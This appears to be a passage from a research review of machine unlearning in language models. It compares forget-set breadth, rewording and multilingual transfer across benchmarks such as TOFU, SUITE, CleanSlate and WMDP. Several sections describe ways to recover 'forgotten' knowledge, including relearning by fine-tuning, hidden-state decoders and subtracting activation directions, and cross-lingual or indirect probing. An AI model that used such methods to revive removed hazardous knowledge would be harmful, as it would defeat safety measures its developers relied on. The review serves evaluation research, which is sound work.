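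Some questions may not require the forgotten fact. One modus tollens example asks what follows if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and a certain person won't learn it. A model that had never read Harry Potter could answer that this person isn't a student of Dumbledore, because that follows from the premises. A low forget quality on such questions would show that the model can still reason. Chains have a milder version of the problem, because someone who had forgotten Louis Joseph's nationality could guess "Europe" from his name. The benchmark has no retain-only reference model to measure how often this happens.

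High scores are ambiguous too. In one of the benchmark's tests on Llama, PALU halved the model's general reasoning score, which would make it fail many indirect questions even if it still remembered the facts. RMU barely changed general reasoning in the same comparison, so its high scores must have another explanation. They also did not carry over to Qwen3-14B, where RMU scored 14.3 on elimination.

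Qian and colleagues conclude that the most resistant form depends on the unlearning method. Elimination was consistently among the hardest for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, while modus tollens and rule questions were often hardest for PALU and attention shifting. Their results are good evidence that testing with only direct and chained questions can mislead, but weaker evidence about where the facts are stored.

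### Indirect questions kept out of training

SUITE, a benchmark introduced in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, July 2026), tests retrieval more cleanly. It covers four real topics, with 25 facts about each. For the 1986 Challenger disaster, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. The indirect question asks how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. The model has to identify the disaster before it can retrieve the number, and it is hard to see how it could deduce 73 from other stored facts.

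Training uses direct and reverse questions but never indirect ones. Each test question comes in 15 wordings, and a fact counts as remembered if any wording reveals it. Peleg and colleagues compared this training with a narrower version, in which the forget set had only direct questions and the retain set was less varied. The table shows the percentage of the 25 Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B still revealed.

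| Method | Narrow training: direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | SUITE training: direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each fact is 4 percent of the total, so after narrow training with NPO, indirect questions revealed three facts that direct questions had not, and after SUITE training they revealed one such fact. Differences this small could arise because 30 wordings give a model more chances to reveal a fact than 15 do. RMU's rise from 4 to 80 percent is much too large to explain this way.

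After narrow training, RMU disrupted the model's answers whenever the capitalised word "Challenger" appeared, even in questions unrelated to the shuttle, but "challenger" in lower case had no such effect. This helps to explain RMU's failure, since indirect and reverse questions leave out the name and so avoid the trigger. In this case, unlearning had mostly blocked one route to the knowledge. Adding reverse questions to the forget set barely helped, even though the model was then trained on questions without the name.

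For the other methods, SUITE training reduced leakage on indirect questions that were not in the forget set, but it isn't clear how much of the reduction came from the reverse questions, because the retain set also changed. It now included other facts about the shuttle, questions phrased like the forget questions, and unrelated uses of the word "Challenger". With gradient difference, accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent, close to the original 51.1 percent.

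JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse even when part of the correct answer is already in place. After unlearning all four topics in turn, the Llama model revealed 3 percent of the facts through direct, reverse or indirect questions, down from 95 percent. Prompts in French and Spanish, role-playing and other tricks revealed no additional facts. Refusal training can therefore work against kinds of prompts that were not in the forget set, at least in a small model and for well-defined topics. It may do so by teaching the model to recognise the topic, in which case the facts could still be in the weights.

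## How the breadth of the forget set changes what leaks

If leaks come from routes that the forget set left out, adding those routes should prevent some of the leaks. This is hard to test because a broader forget set usually differs from a narrow one in other ways too. Suppose a developer has one question for each of 100 facts and adds nine rewordings of each question, which makes the forget set ten times as large. If the developer still makes five passes through it, the model takes ten times as many training steps and will probably lose more access to the facts, even on the original questions. Leakage on a Spanish or reversed question could then fall because of the extra training alone.

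Researchers also use "diversity" to mean different things. A forget set can look varied without reaching any single fact in more ways. For example, it might contain one question per fact and change the style from one fact to the next, or it might cover more facts. Most of the published evidence concerns these other kinds of variety.

### Forgetting the phrase and keeping the name

Unlearning on TOFU's name questions, as mentioned earlier, suppresses the stock phrase in the answers more than the names. Yoon and colleagues measured this by unlearning ten authors from a Llama-2-7B model. They split each answer, such as "The author's full name is Hina Ameen", into the phrase and the name, and calculated

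loss ratio = average loss on the phrase / average loss on the name

Loss is the negative log-probability per token, so it rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the words. At a ratio of 1, unlearning has suppressed both parts equally. The ratio kept rising during unlearning. The linear illustration suggests that this happens because every example pushes the shared phrase in the same direction, while each name is pushed only by its own question.

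The researchers tested whether the unlearned model could still produce the names by giving it the question and the beginning of the answer, stopping just before the name. It supplied the right name about 90 percent of the time, more often than when it had only the question.

How well fine-tuning brought the names back also depended on wording. Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about other authors restored them, as described earlier, but fine-tuning on other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, was much less effective. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on those facts restored no names. A retain-only model never produced the names after either kind of fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself did not supply them.

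The same thing happened with knowledge from a model's original training. After unlearning Harry Potter trivia, Llama-2-7B recovered many of its answers from trivia about characters like Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes. Passages about Harry Potter himself had little effect, although they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. In a third test, the researchers unlearned biomedical papers and then fine-tuned the model on sentences from one of them, with the key terms replaced by words like "kayaks" and "viaducts". This restored nearly all of the lost knowledge and worked better than nonsense questions phrased like the test questions. Recovery depended on how closely the text resembled the forget set.

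### Rewording the forget questions

Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the name questions, a remedy they call syntactic diversification. One new question opens with "Someone born in Kuwait City on September 8, 1956" and ends by asking who it was. They discarded rewordings that changed the meaning or were too much alike. They measured the similarity of two questions as

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one into the other / length of the longer one)

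| Measure | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the relearning questions | 0.4513 | 0.2241 |
| Loss ratio | Keeps rising | Settles near 1 |
| Names supplied when the answer is begun for the model | About 90% | 30% after 25 steps, then 0% |
| Names returning on fine-tuning after 50 unlearning steps | Yes | None |
| Average score on the retain set | 0.1607 | 0.3128 |

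Rewordings from the much smaller Llama-3-8B protected against relearning almost as well as those from GPT-4o.

The experiment mainly measures resistance to relearning, which is different from leakage through untrained routes. It covers one type of question about ten authors and doesn't test translations, reversals or multiple choice on the reworded version. The fine-tuning questions kept TOFU's original style, so someone who fine-tuned on questions in many styles might still recover the names.

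The reworded set also made the model forget in fewer steps, so after 50 steps the model had gone further past the point where the names disappeared. That extra forgetting may explain some of the model's resistance to relearning.

It is also unclear whether the reworded set included more phrasings of each fact. GPT-4o wrote several versions of each question, but the paper's examples show only one per author, each in a different style, with the original answer unchanged. If the final set was the same, each name was still trained on only one phrasing, and the benefit came from breaking up the pattern that the questions shared.

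There is some evidence that unlearning transfers across wordings, though. The average similarity fell to about the level of TOFU's questions on other subjects (0.2349), which suggests that the rewordings replaced the original questions. If so, the original wording was not used in unlearning, yet the model stopped giving the names in response to it too.

Other methods try to solve the same problem without adding wordings to the forget set. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight unlearning toward informative tokens. They find that these tokens tend to have higher entropy than structural ones, meaning the model is less certain what comes next. They report more effective unlearning and less damage than with earlier methods that select tokens. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ready2Unlearn*, prepare a model for unlearning while it is still learning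 the data. In an example from the Enron emails, unlearning raised a prepared model's loss most on distinctive words such as a login name and password, but raised an unprepared model's loss more evenly. If such methods work as well as rewording, the gain from rewording may not come from covering more routes to the fact.

### Covering more of a subject

For a whole subject such as biosecurity, a developer also has to decide which facts to include. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to select them. Given only the name of a subject, GPT-4o-mini lists 10 subfields. For each, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then writes five short textbook chapters per bullet point, and the 20,000 longest sentences from the 4,000 chapters become the forget set.

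They tested these sets on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with three unlearning methods, and scored each result as

score = ½ × (percentage fall in accuracy on the subject) − ½ × (average percentage fall in general ability)

For example, with RMU and a forget set chosen by experts, Mistral's biosecurity accuracy fell by 54 percent and its general ability by 5 percent, giving a score of 24.5. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and method. The lower rows show results for versions of the process with steps removed, which produce more repetitive text.

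| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers or other text chosen by experts; excerpts from the novels | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Textbook, all steps | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Textbook without bullet points | 13.5 | 17.4 | Not tested |
| Textbook without bullet points or reader levels | 12.7 | 17.8 | Not tested |
| Textbook chapters written directly | 14.2 | 16.9 | 21.7 |

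The full process did best among the textbook versions for biosecurity and Harry Potter. In cybersecurity, diversity made almost no difference. Even in biosecurity, results did not improve steadily with diversity, since the most repetitive version beat the two with intermediate diversity.

A ceiling on the score may explain part of the cybersecurity result. Mistral started at 41.5 percent accuracy on those four-option questions, so unlearning that lowered it to chance with no other damage would score about 20. In biosecurity, where it started at 67.5 percent, the same outcome would score about 31. The repetitive cybersecurity sets already scored close to their limit, so greater diversity could add little.

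The amount of text probably doesn't explain the differences. Zhu and colleagues searched the same range of training settings for every set, and an RMU run used at most 100 steps of four examples, so it saw no more than 400 examples however large the forget set was. But removing the subfields and bullet points also changes which facts the text covers. The experiment is evidence that variety in content and wording together helps unlearning, but it doesn't show how much more a model forgets when the same facts appear in more forms.

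The advantage of textbooks over the novels is less certain, because some of the reported Harry Potter results are inconsistent. For Mistral unlearned with RMU on novel excerpts, the individual benchmark scores imply a 3 percent loss of general ability, but the summary column gives 38 percent.

### Asking the model what it knows

A developer can also build the forget set from the model's own answers. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, prompt the model for triples about a person, keep those that the original model accepts as true, and turn each into a sentence that begins with the person's name. Unlearning then lowers the probability of the rest of the sentence. They prompt for new triples throughout unlearning, so the forget set is updated to match what the model still outputs about the person.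 They alternate between unlearning these sentences and unlearning longer descriptions of the person, which the original model generates at the start.

The tests on 30 real people either describe a person and ask for the name, or give the name and ask for a fact. Both count only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning. These percentages show how many of those questions Mistral-7B still got right after unlearning with gradient ascent. Coverage is the share of the facts the model knew about the person that appeared among its triples.

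| Forget text | Target person named | Target's facts given | Other people named | Other people's facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 80.1 | 23.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 |
| Descriptions only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 33.1 |
| Both, 38% coverage | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 |
| Both, 88% coverage | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 89.1 |

The first row resembles the leakage we would expect from the reversal curse. The triples trained the model only from the name to the fact, and it could still give the name from a description in 80 percent of cases. However, training stopped once the model could produce no more valid triples, so this version may also have had less training than the others.

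Leakage was already zero at 38 percent coverage, so higher coverage could not reduce it. Most of the facts the model could recall before unlearning had never appeared as triples at that coverage, yet afterward it recalled none of the facts, whether or not they had appeared. The descriptions may have contained the facts missing from the triples, or the model may have stopped producing any correct answers about the person. A retain-only model would probably still get some answers right, such as a nationality inferred from a surname, so zero leakage suggests suppression of the whole topic more than removal of particular facts.

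The benefit of higher coverage was that the model kept more of its other knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on facts about other people rose from 70.3 to 85.7 percent, a larger gain than in Mistral. This may overstate what a developer could achieve, because the relation types used in the high-coverage prompts came from the same dataset as the test question templates.

### From a request to a forget set

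A person who asks a company to remove a song from its model won't know where the model learned the lyrics. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, built the CleanSlate benchmark to study this problem, using 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They found exact fragments of the lyrics to "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Lines from the song also turned up in computer code and a sandwich review. Some of a work's text can even predate the work. About 20 percent of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched a corpus older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

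The benchmark gives the model 100 characters of a work and measures the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if that probability is at least 0.001. Each request names 50 works. Jha and colleagues compared forget sets retrieved from training corpora with one made from the test passages, which no real developer would have. The table gives the percentage fall in extractable passages, first for the requested works and then for the works the model should keep, averaged over three models. UNDIAL trains a model toward an adjusted version of its own predictions.

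| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later training corpus | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact matches, later training corpus | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| The test passages | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

The results in the table depend on the unlearning method as well as the contents of the forget set. UNDIAL removed 98 percent using the first retrieved set, whereas the SimNPO results alone would suggest that a forget set must contain the exact text to be removed. The retrieved sets also differed in size, and because the number of passes was fixed, larger sets meant more training steps. CleanSlate is therefore good evidence that the choice of forget text matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

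None of these combinations was selective. Whenever most of the requested text disappeared, so did most of the text from other works.

Facts about the works survived better than their wording. After SimNPO training on the test passages, OLMo-3-32B had no extractable passages left from the requested works and had lost 97 percent of those from other works, but its accuracy on factual questions about the songs and books fell by only 2.7 percentage points. Jha and colleagues want a model to keep such knowledge, since a song's owner has no claim on facts about it. However, anyone who tries to remove facts by training on passages of raw text may find that the model still answers questions about those facts even when it can no longer continue the passages.

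### When the wording and size matter little

Some experiments seem to contradict the idea that wording matters. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the forget set before unlearning. They masked 30 percent of the words, had a language model rewrite each passage, or had it rewrite the passage with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. A model that had scored 63.9 percent on WMDP's biosecurity questions scored 32.3 percent after RMU unlearning on the original text, 33.8 percent with masking, 31.4 percent with rewriting, and 31.3 and 32.2 percent with the two kinds of watermark.

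The questions the models got wrong also overlapped by more than 93 percent, but even unrelated errors would overlap considerably, because each model got about two thirds of the questions wrong.

Wang and colleagues attribute the stability to important terms, such as disease names, most of which survived the changes. In one example, 94.5 percent of them survived rewriting. Unlearning on the important terms alone worked about as well as using the full text. Forgetting weakened when masking exceeded 30 percent or a strong watermark garbled the text.

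Their test on the Harry Potter books is better evidence of transfer. After NPO on only rewritten passages, the score for reproducing the original text fell from 99.80 to 0.06, so forgetting can extend beyond the exact wording in the forget set. Some of the fall may be general damage, since the score for knowledge the model should have kept also dropped, from 66.9 to 50.7. When the forget set held the original passages, that score dropped to 57.2.

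These results are consistent with the benefit of rewording TOFU's questions. Each rewritten passage replaced its original, so there was still only one version of each. Passages from scientific papers and novels also don't all repeat a common phrase the way TOFU's name questions do, so rewriting had no shared template to break.

Unlearning with a small part of a forget set, called a coreset, can work as well as using the whole set. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) tested random subsets with RMU and NPO on WMDP and on MUSE's books and news. Models unlearned with these subsets could match those unlearned with the full set in both forgetting and general ability.

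This is evidence against the value of adding text, but a random subset of varied documents is still varied. The result also implies that models forget facts the subset never mentioned, probably because training on part of a topic suppresses the rest of it. That is transfer between facts rather than between routes to the same fact. The comparison scores models on the benchmarks' own tests, and a small subset could match the full set on those tests while leaving more knowledge reachable through translated or indirect questions.

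### What breadth costs

Rewording the questions improved retention in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, apparently because the model needed fewer steps to forget. The average score on the retain set almost doubled, but from a very low level. The word-overlap part of that score rose from 0.10 to 0.41, whereas Maini and colleagues' Llama-2-7B scored 0.985 on TOFU's authors before any unlearning. Even with the reworded questions, the model had lost most of its ability to answer about authors it was supposed to remember.

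Duan and colleagues found the opposite relation. They prepared an image classifier to forget handwritten digits and varied how many of the ten were in the forget set. As they added digits, the model kept less of its accuracy on the rest, though the decline eventually levelled off. They suggest that when a model's capacity is fixed, preparing to forget more features competes with preserving others.

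The two results are consistent because the forget sets became more diverse in different ways. Rewording a question about an author's name keeps the target fact the same, while adding a digit gives the model something else to forget. The digit experiment is therefore little evidence about the downsides of adding wordings, and a small image classifier is a weak guide to language models in any case. The experiment is more relevant to a developer who expands a forget set from one person to a whole family, or from a target fact to everything that implies it.

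Covering some routes to a fact adds material to the forget set that other knowledge depends on. For example, a song's lyrics contain common phrases, and a set of supporting facts about the Weasleys includes their parents. In Skow and colleagues' experiments, adding languages raised the rate of gibberish but hardly changed the damage to retained facts. The unlearning method can matter as much as the forget set. In CleanSlate, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 10.4 percentage points on general tests when it was trained on the test passages with SimNPO, but only 0.8 points when it was trained on the same passages with UNDIAL.

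Broad forget sets also take more work to prepare. Someone has to check the new questions, because a rewording that changes a date or adds a detail may train the model to forget something else. Translations need a checker who reads the language.

### A comparison that would isolate breadth

A fair test would give every forget set the same facts and the same number of examples. With 12 examples per fact, for instance, it could compare four sets:

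| Forget set | Wordings per fact | Times each wording appears |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, same style for every fact | 1 | 12 |
| One wording, styles varying between facts | 1 | 12 |
| Three wordings | 3 | 4 |
| Twelve wordings | 12 | 1 |

The second set breaks up any shared template without giving the model another route to any fact. Yoon and colleagues' reworded questions may have been closer to this set than to the last one. If the second set reduced leakage as much as twelve wordings did, the benefit would come from directing the update at the right words, and a token-weighting method like Koh and colleagues' might do the same with the original questions.

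All four runs would use the same retain set. The experimenters would save each model at regular intervals and compare the checkpoints where residual access on each model's own trained wordings had fallen to the same level, say 5 percent. The forget sets may need different numbers of steps to reach that level, so a second comparison at equal steps would show how much of any difference came from faster forgetting.

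The test questions would then include wordings that none of the sets contained, and reversed, translated and multiple-choice versions. A retain-only model would supply the reference scores. In the linear illustration with an overlap of 0.5, unlearning twelve wordings would leave about 8 percent residual access on an untrained route, compared with 50 percent after unlearning one. Real rewordings of one question probably overlap much more with each other than with a Spanish or reversed question. If so, unlearning twelve wordings could block nearly every other paraphrase but leave the fact reachable through Spanish or reversed questions, and a forget set of 12 examples would work better with fewer wordings and more languages and formats.

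## Experiments that separate shared representations from copies

Leakage alone is consistent with both shared representations and separate copies, so a better test changes how the model stores a fact or interferes with what it has stored. Experimenters can control how many phrasings of each fact the model learns. They can also look for a representation that several phrasings share, then remove or reverse it.

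### Facts taught in one wording or three

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B facts about invented families or TOFU's authors, stating each fact in one wording or three. They then used gradient ascent or task vectors to unlearn 100 of the 862 family facts, or 40 of the facts about authors. The forget set stated each fact in one or three new wordings. The test used another wording, which was close to the earlier ones but had not appeared in teaching or unlearning.

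Their measure, Norm-AUC, captures how selective the unlearning is. They unlearn at increasing strength, each time recording the average probability of the facts to forget and of the facts to keep. They divide each score by its starting value, plot the keep score against the forget score, and take the area under the curve. If both scores fall at the same rate, the curve is a diagonal and the area is 0.5. If the forget score reaches zero before the keep score drops, the area is 1. A model whose keep score is at 80 percent when its forget score is at 50 percent gets 0.65, if straight lines connect that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

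Norm-AUC does not measure residual access. It uses no retain-only reference model, and two models with the same Norm-AUC could leak very different amounts at the strength a developer chose.

The table averages the published values over both unlearning methods, both kinds of forget set and all the models tested (three for the families, two for the authors).

| How the model learned the facts | Families | Authors |
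|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Three wordings for facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| One wording for facts to forget, three for the rest | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mixed passages; forget scattered facts | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Mixed passages; forget everything about some people | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Passages with one sentence per fact; forget scattered facts | 0.60 | Not tested |

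Even before unlearning, a model is unlikely to store a wholly separate copy of a fact for each wording. After Llama-2-7B was trained on one wording of each family fact, it gave the right word an average probability of 0.47 in an unseen wording. Training on three wordings raised that to 0.68. Some of the 0.47 comes from guessing, because the scored word can be a relation such as "father", but wholly separate copies would not explain the rise.

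Paraphrasing only the facts to forget made unlearning harder in 19 of 20 comparisons, and paraphrasing only the retained facts made it easier in 19 of 20. Either partly overlapping copies or a single shared store would explain both results. The number of passes through the training data was fixed, so a fact with three wordings also had three times as many training examples. That extra training should make even a single store harder to erase. Repeating one wording three times would have separated the effect of the number of wordings from that of the amount of training.

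The accounts' predictions differ more when every fact has three wordings. With partial copies, the two effects should roughly cancel. If varied wording instead makes the model organise its facts better, as Wu and colleagues suggest, unlearning should get easier. Unlearning was easier in 18 of 20 comparisons and tied in the other two. Wu and colleagues reported in a 2025 draft that the benefit also appeared on the wordings used in teaching.

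The gain is small, however. Across all 20 comparisons, average Norm-AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.639. Adding the separate effects of paraphrasing the forgotten facts and paraphrasing the retained facts would give 0.617, so better organisation can explain only about 0.02 of the rise. With gradient difference on the family facts, the gain was at most 0.003. None of the unlearning was very selective. When Llama's probability on the target family facts had dropped to 0.1, its probability on the retained ones averaged 0.17 with one wording per fact and 0.19 with three.

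This experiment also comes close to comparing narrow and broad forget sets under equal training, because gradient ascent used the same number of steps and batch size whether the forget set had one wording per fact or three. Averaged over the four conditions without passages, Norm-AUC for gradient ascent was 0.60 with one wording and 0.61 with three. It rose more for task vectors, from 0.61 to 0.65, but the extra wordings also meant more training for that method. Breadth by itself therefore seems to have made little difference to selectivity when measured by leakage to one more paraphrase.

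The mixed passages had a much larger effect. Each passage summarised everything about one person, and the model was trained on three versions of it. When some facts were to be forgotten and others kept, the model lost both at nearly the same rate, with individual values between 0.45 and 0.58. Wu and colleagues suspect that the shared wording ties the facts together during learning, and they cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a person's name came to encode every fact in a biography. Both accounts of storage allow this kind of sharing between different facts. A question about Richard Perry's job may overlap as much with one about his birthplace as with a rewording of itself. Putting each fact in its own sentence helped, even within the same passage. Ordinary documents mix facts, so benchmarks that teach isolated question-answer pairs may make unlearning look easier than it is.

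### Facts taught in several languages

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into four languages. German shares both its script and its language family with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. They trained models to respond to questions about two authors with refusals such as "I'm not sure". A second model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

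When Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts in English, unlearning in German lowered its score on English questions by 17 points, in Turkish by 16, in Russian by 13 and in Chinese by 7. This order is consistent with both script and language family affecting transfer, but the confidence intervals extend 6 to 13 points either side. The contrast is clearer for facts taught in German, where unlearning in English lowered the score by 41 points and unlearning in any other foreign language lowered it by at most 10. English may also have a larger effect because it is one of the languages Qwen was trained on most. These varying amounts of transfer fit partly overlapping representations better than fully shared representations or entirely separate copies.

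When questioned in other languages, the model could often retrieve facts it had been taught only in English, even when it seemed not to know them. Qwen scored 11 when asked in German, but 72 when asked in German and told to reply in English. Evidently it could retrieve what it had learned in English from a German question, but had difficulty producing the answer in German. Language pairs with larger gains from changing the reply language also tended to show more transfer of unlearning, with a correlation of 0.50.

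Models that learned every fact in all five languages are the most useful for distinguishing between the accounts, because they could have formed a separate copy of each fact for each language. The table shows the change in score after unlearning in some of the languages.

| Languages in the forget set | English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
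| English | −88 | −45 | −49 | −19 | −8 |
| German | −39 | −84 | −28 | −21 | −8 |
| Turkish | −32 | −30 | −87 | −11 | −5 |
| English, German and Turkish | −94 | −94 | −89 | −63 | −58 |

Unlearning in any one of the three languages barely lowered the score on Chinese questions, but unlearning in all three lowered it by 58 points, give or take 20. In the linear illustration, the joint effect could not exceed the sum of the separate effects, which is 21 points here. Scores on retained facts fell by only 1 or 2 points, so general damage does not explain the result. Part of the difference may come from extra training, because three languages meant three times as many examples in the same number of passes. Seeing refusals in three languages may also have taught the model to decline questions about these two authors in any language. It would then refuse in Chinese even if a separate Chinese copy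 of the facts remained intact.

### Reversing the suppression

Xiang and colleagues found signs that unlearning had suppressed the facts without erasing them. They compared the model's hidden states at the end of each question before and after unlearning. The states pointed in nearly the same direction for about the first two thirds of the layers and then diverged, so the researchers infer that unlearning mostly leaves retrieval intact and disrupts how the model produces the answer.

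The late divergence is partly a product of the method, though, because a model about to write "I'm not sure" needs different late activations from one about to name a literary genre, whether or not the stored fact has changed. The two models also differed in earlier layers. The average position of the hidden states shifted by a similar amount at every depth, and for Chinese questions the models were clearly separate by layer 10.

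Their attempt to reverse the change is stronger evidence. They made a second unlearned model, which had forgotten different authors, and used only English questions to average the difference between its activations and those of the model before unlearning. This gave one direction per layer. Subtracting these directions at three consecutive layers of the first unlearned model recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma-2-9B. It also recovered some answers in other languages, especially Chinese. Random directions of the same size recovered much less. The researchers tuned the strength of the subtraction on the forgotten questions, so these figures are upper limits. The method also worked after gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train the model to refuse.

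### How an off-switch can look like a store

A single repair that revives many routes is what the shared-representation account predicts. Separate copies behind one off-switch would give the same result. Let m₁ and m₂ be the strengths of an English and a Chinese copy of a fact, and let g be a gate that both answers must pass through. All three start at 1, and the scores are

s₁ = g × m₁

s₂ = g × m₂

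With the weights in the order g, m₁, m₂, the gradients of the English and Chinese scores are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so their overlap is 1/2. Unlearning in English lowers g, which also lowers the Chinese score, and restoring g raises both scores again.

The same equations also describe a single store of strength g, with m₁ and m₂ as the paths into it from English and Chinese, so every prediction about transfer stays the same.

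A store has to contain the particular fact, whereas the same gate can control access to many facts. Xiang and colleagues calculated their direction from other authors, so it carried no information about the forgotten ones and must have reopened something like a gate. The facts behind that gate could have been stored in one place or several.

### Removing what the languages share

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck tried to remove the common part of a fact's representation from the weights. They used TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with romanised versions of the last two. Their method, UNLEARN, finds the few directions in weight space that encode the target facts in a given language by comparing the weight changes those facts cause with those caused by unrelated tasks. It then projects these directions out of the weights.

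Researchers divided the directions for each language into a part common to all languages and a remainder. Removing the common part made the model forget in every language, with little loss of general performance. Removing one language's remainder made the model forget in that language and had little effect on the others.

In this experiment, losing either the common part or the Spanish remainder was enough to make the model fail on Spanish questions. If each had held a usable copy of the fact, the model could still have answered from the other. The result fits a single store that the model reaches through different weights for each language. It also fits a fact whose representation is split between shared and language-specific weights, both of which the model needs.

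The measurement is weaker than the design because Lizzo and Heck use TOFU's forget quality, a p-value from a test of whether a model's results on the forget questions differ from a reference model's. A value above 0.1 counts as success. (The original model scores around 10⁻²¹ in one of their tables, which makes sense only if the reference never learned the facts, although they describe the reference as the original model.) Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and a p-value of 0.25 doesn't measure how much access to the facts remains.

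The common part might also be a later step that all the languages use to answer questions about these authors, rather than where the facts are stored. Removing it would then block those answers even if each language had its own copy of the facts. Researchers could settle this by adding the common part to a retain-only model, which would gain the facts only if the common part stores them.

Lizzo and Heck also unlearned in every language except one and tested the omitted one. For Llama 4, this gave a p-value of 0.123 on Hindi, whereas unlearning in any other single language, including romanised Hindi, gave at most 0.086. For Aya 23, however, the p-value on Spanish was lower after unlearning in the six other versions (0.165) than after unlearning in English alone (0.248).

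When UNLEARN was applied to romanised Hindi, forgetting passed the threshold on native script for both Llama 3 and Aya 23. Skow and colleagues had seen near-total failure in the same direction. How far two routes seem to share a fact therefore depends partly on the unlearning method.

### Answers left in the hidden layers

Ordinary unlearning may leave a fact in place even for the phrasings it trains on. In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate decoder to produce answers from the hidden states of each layer of unlearned models, using TOFU, MUSE's news articles and a free-text version of WMDP's biosecurity questions. The decoders often recovered more than the models' answers revealed. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned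 with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder reading layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

They also prove that such a gap is possible. A model's last step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to give every token a score. Suppose that moving the hidden state one unit in some direction raises all the scores by the same amount, to within ε. Equal increases cancel when the model converts scores to probabilities, so the output hardly changes. If μ is the average position along that direction for each possible answer, then under the proof's assumptions

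information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

The amount of information in the hidden state has a lower bound that does not depend on ε. At ε = 0, the output carries no information about that direction, but the hidden state may still contain the answer.

The decoders are an imperfect measure of the gap. They were trained on 80 percent of the forget questions and tested on the other 20 percent. On TOFU, both parts cover the same 20 authors, so a decoder could learn an author's home country from one question and use it to guess the answer to another. Decoders trained on a retain-only model would show how much such guessing achieves, but the study did not include any.

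Every decoder also worked from questions like those in the forget set, so the results cannot show whether a Spanish question draws on the same representation. They do make it less likely that unlearning in English destroys an English copy and leaves copies in other languages intact, because if the answer survives in the hidden layers on the English question, the English copy has not been destroyed.

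Reisizadeh and colleagues used the decoders in an unlearning method, PARS, which trains the model so that the decoders fail at four layers. They then retrained the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. On the news articles, retraining brought the score for reproducing text back up to 41.5 after NPO and 26.8 after PARS, and the score on factual questions to 50.1 and 45.3. On TOFU, the two methods tied at 20.4. These figures come from the results tables, which show smaller gains than those stated in the paper's introduction. Removing the information the decoders could extract made recovery harder on one benchmark but did not prevent it.

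### Recovering facts by training on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted, then tested them on other targeted facts. For knowledge from the original training, this recovered at least 88 percent of the models' accuracy before unlearning. The result held for every method they tried, including gradient ascent, RMU and training on false facts, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

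On a four-option test, correct guesses would inflate this figure somewhat. If a model scored 70 percent before unlearning, the figure would mean that it regained 81 percent of its original accuracy above chance. That is still most of the knowledge, even though the retraining data didn't include the tested facts.

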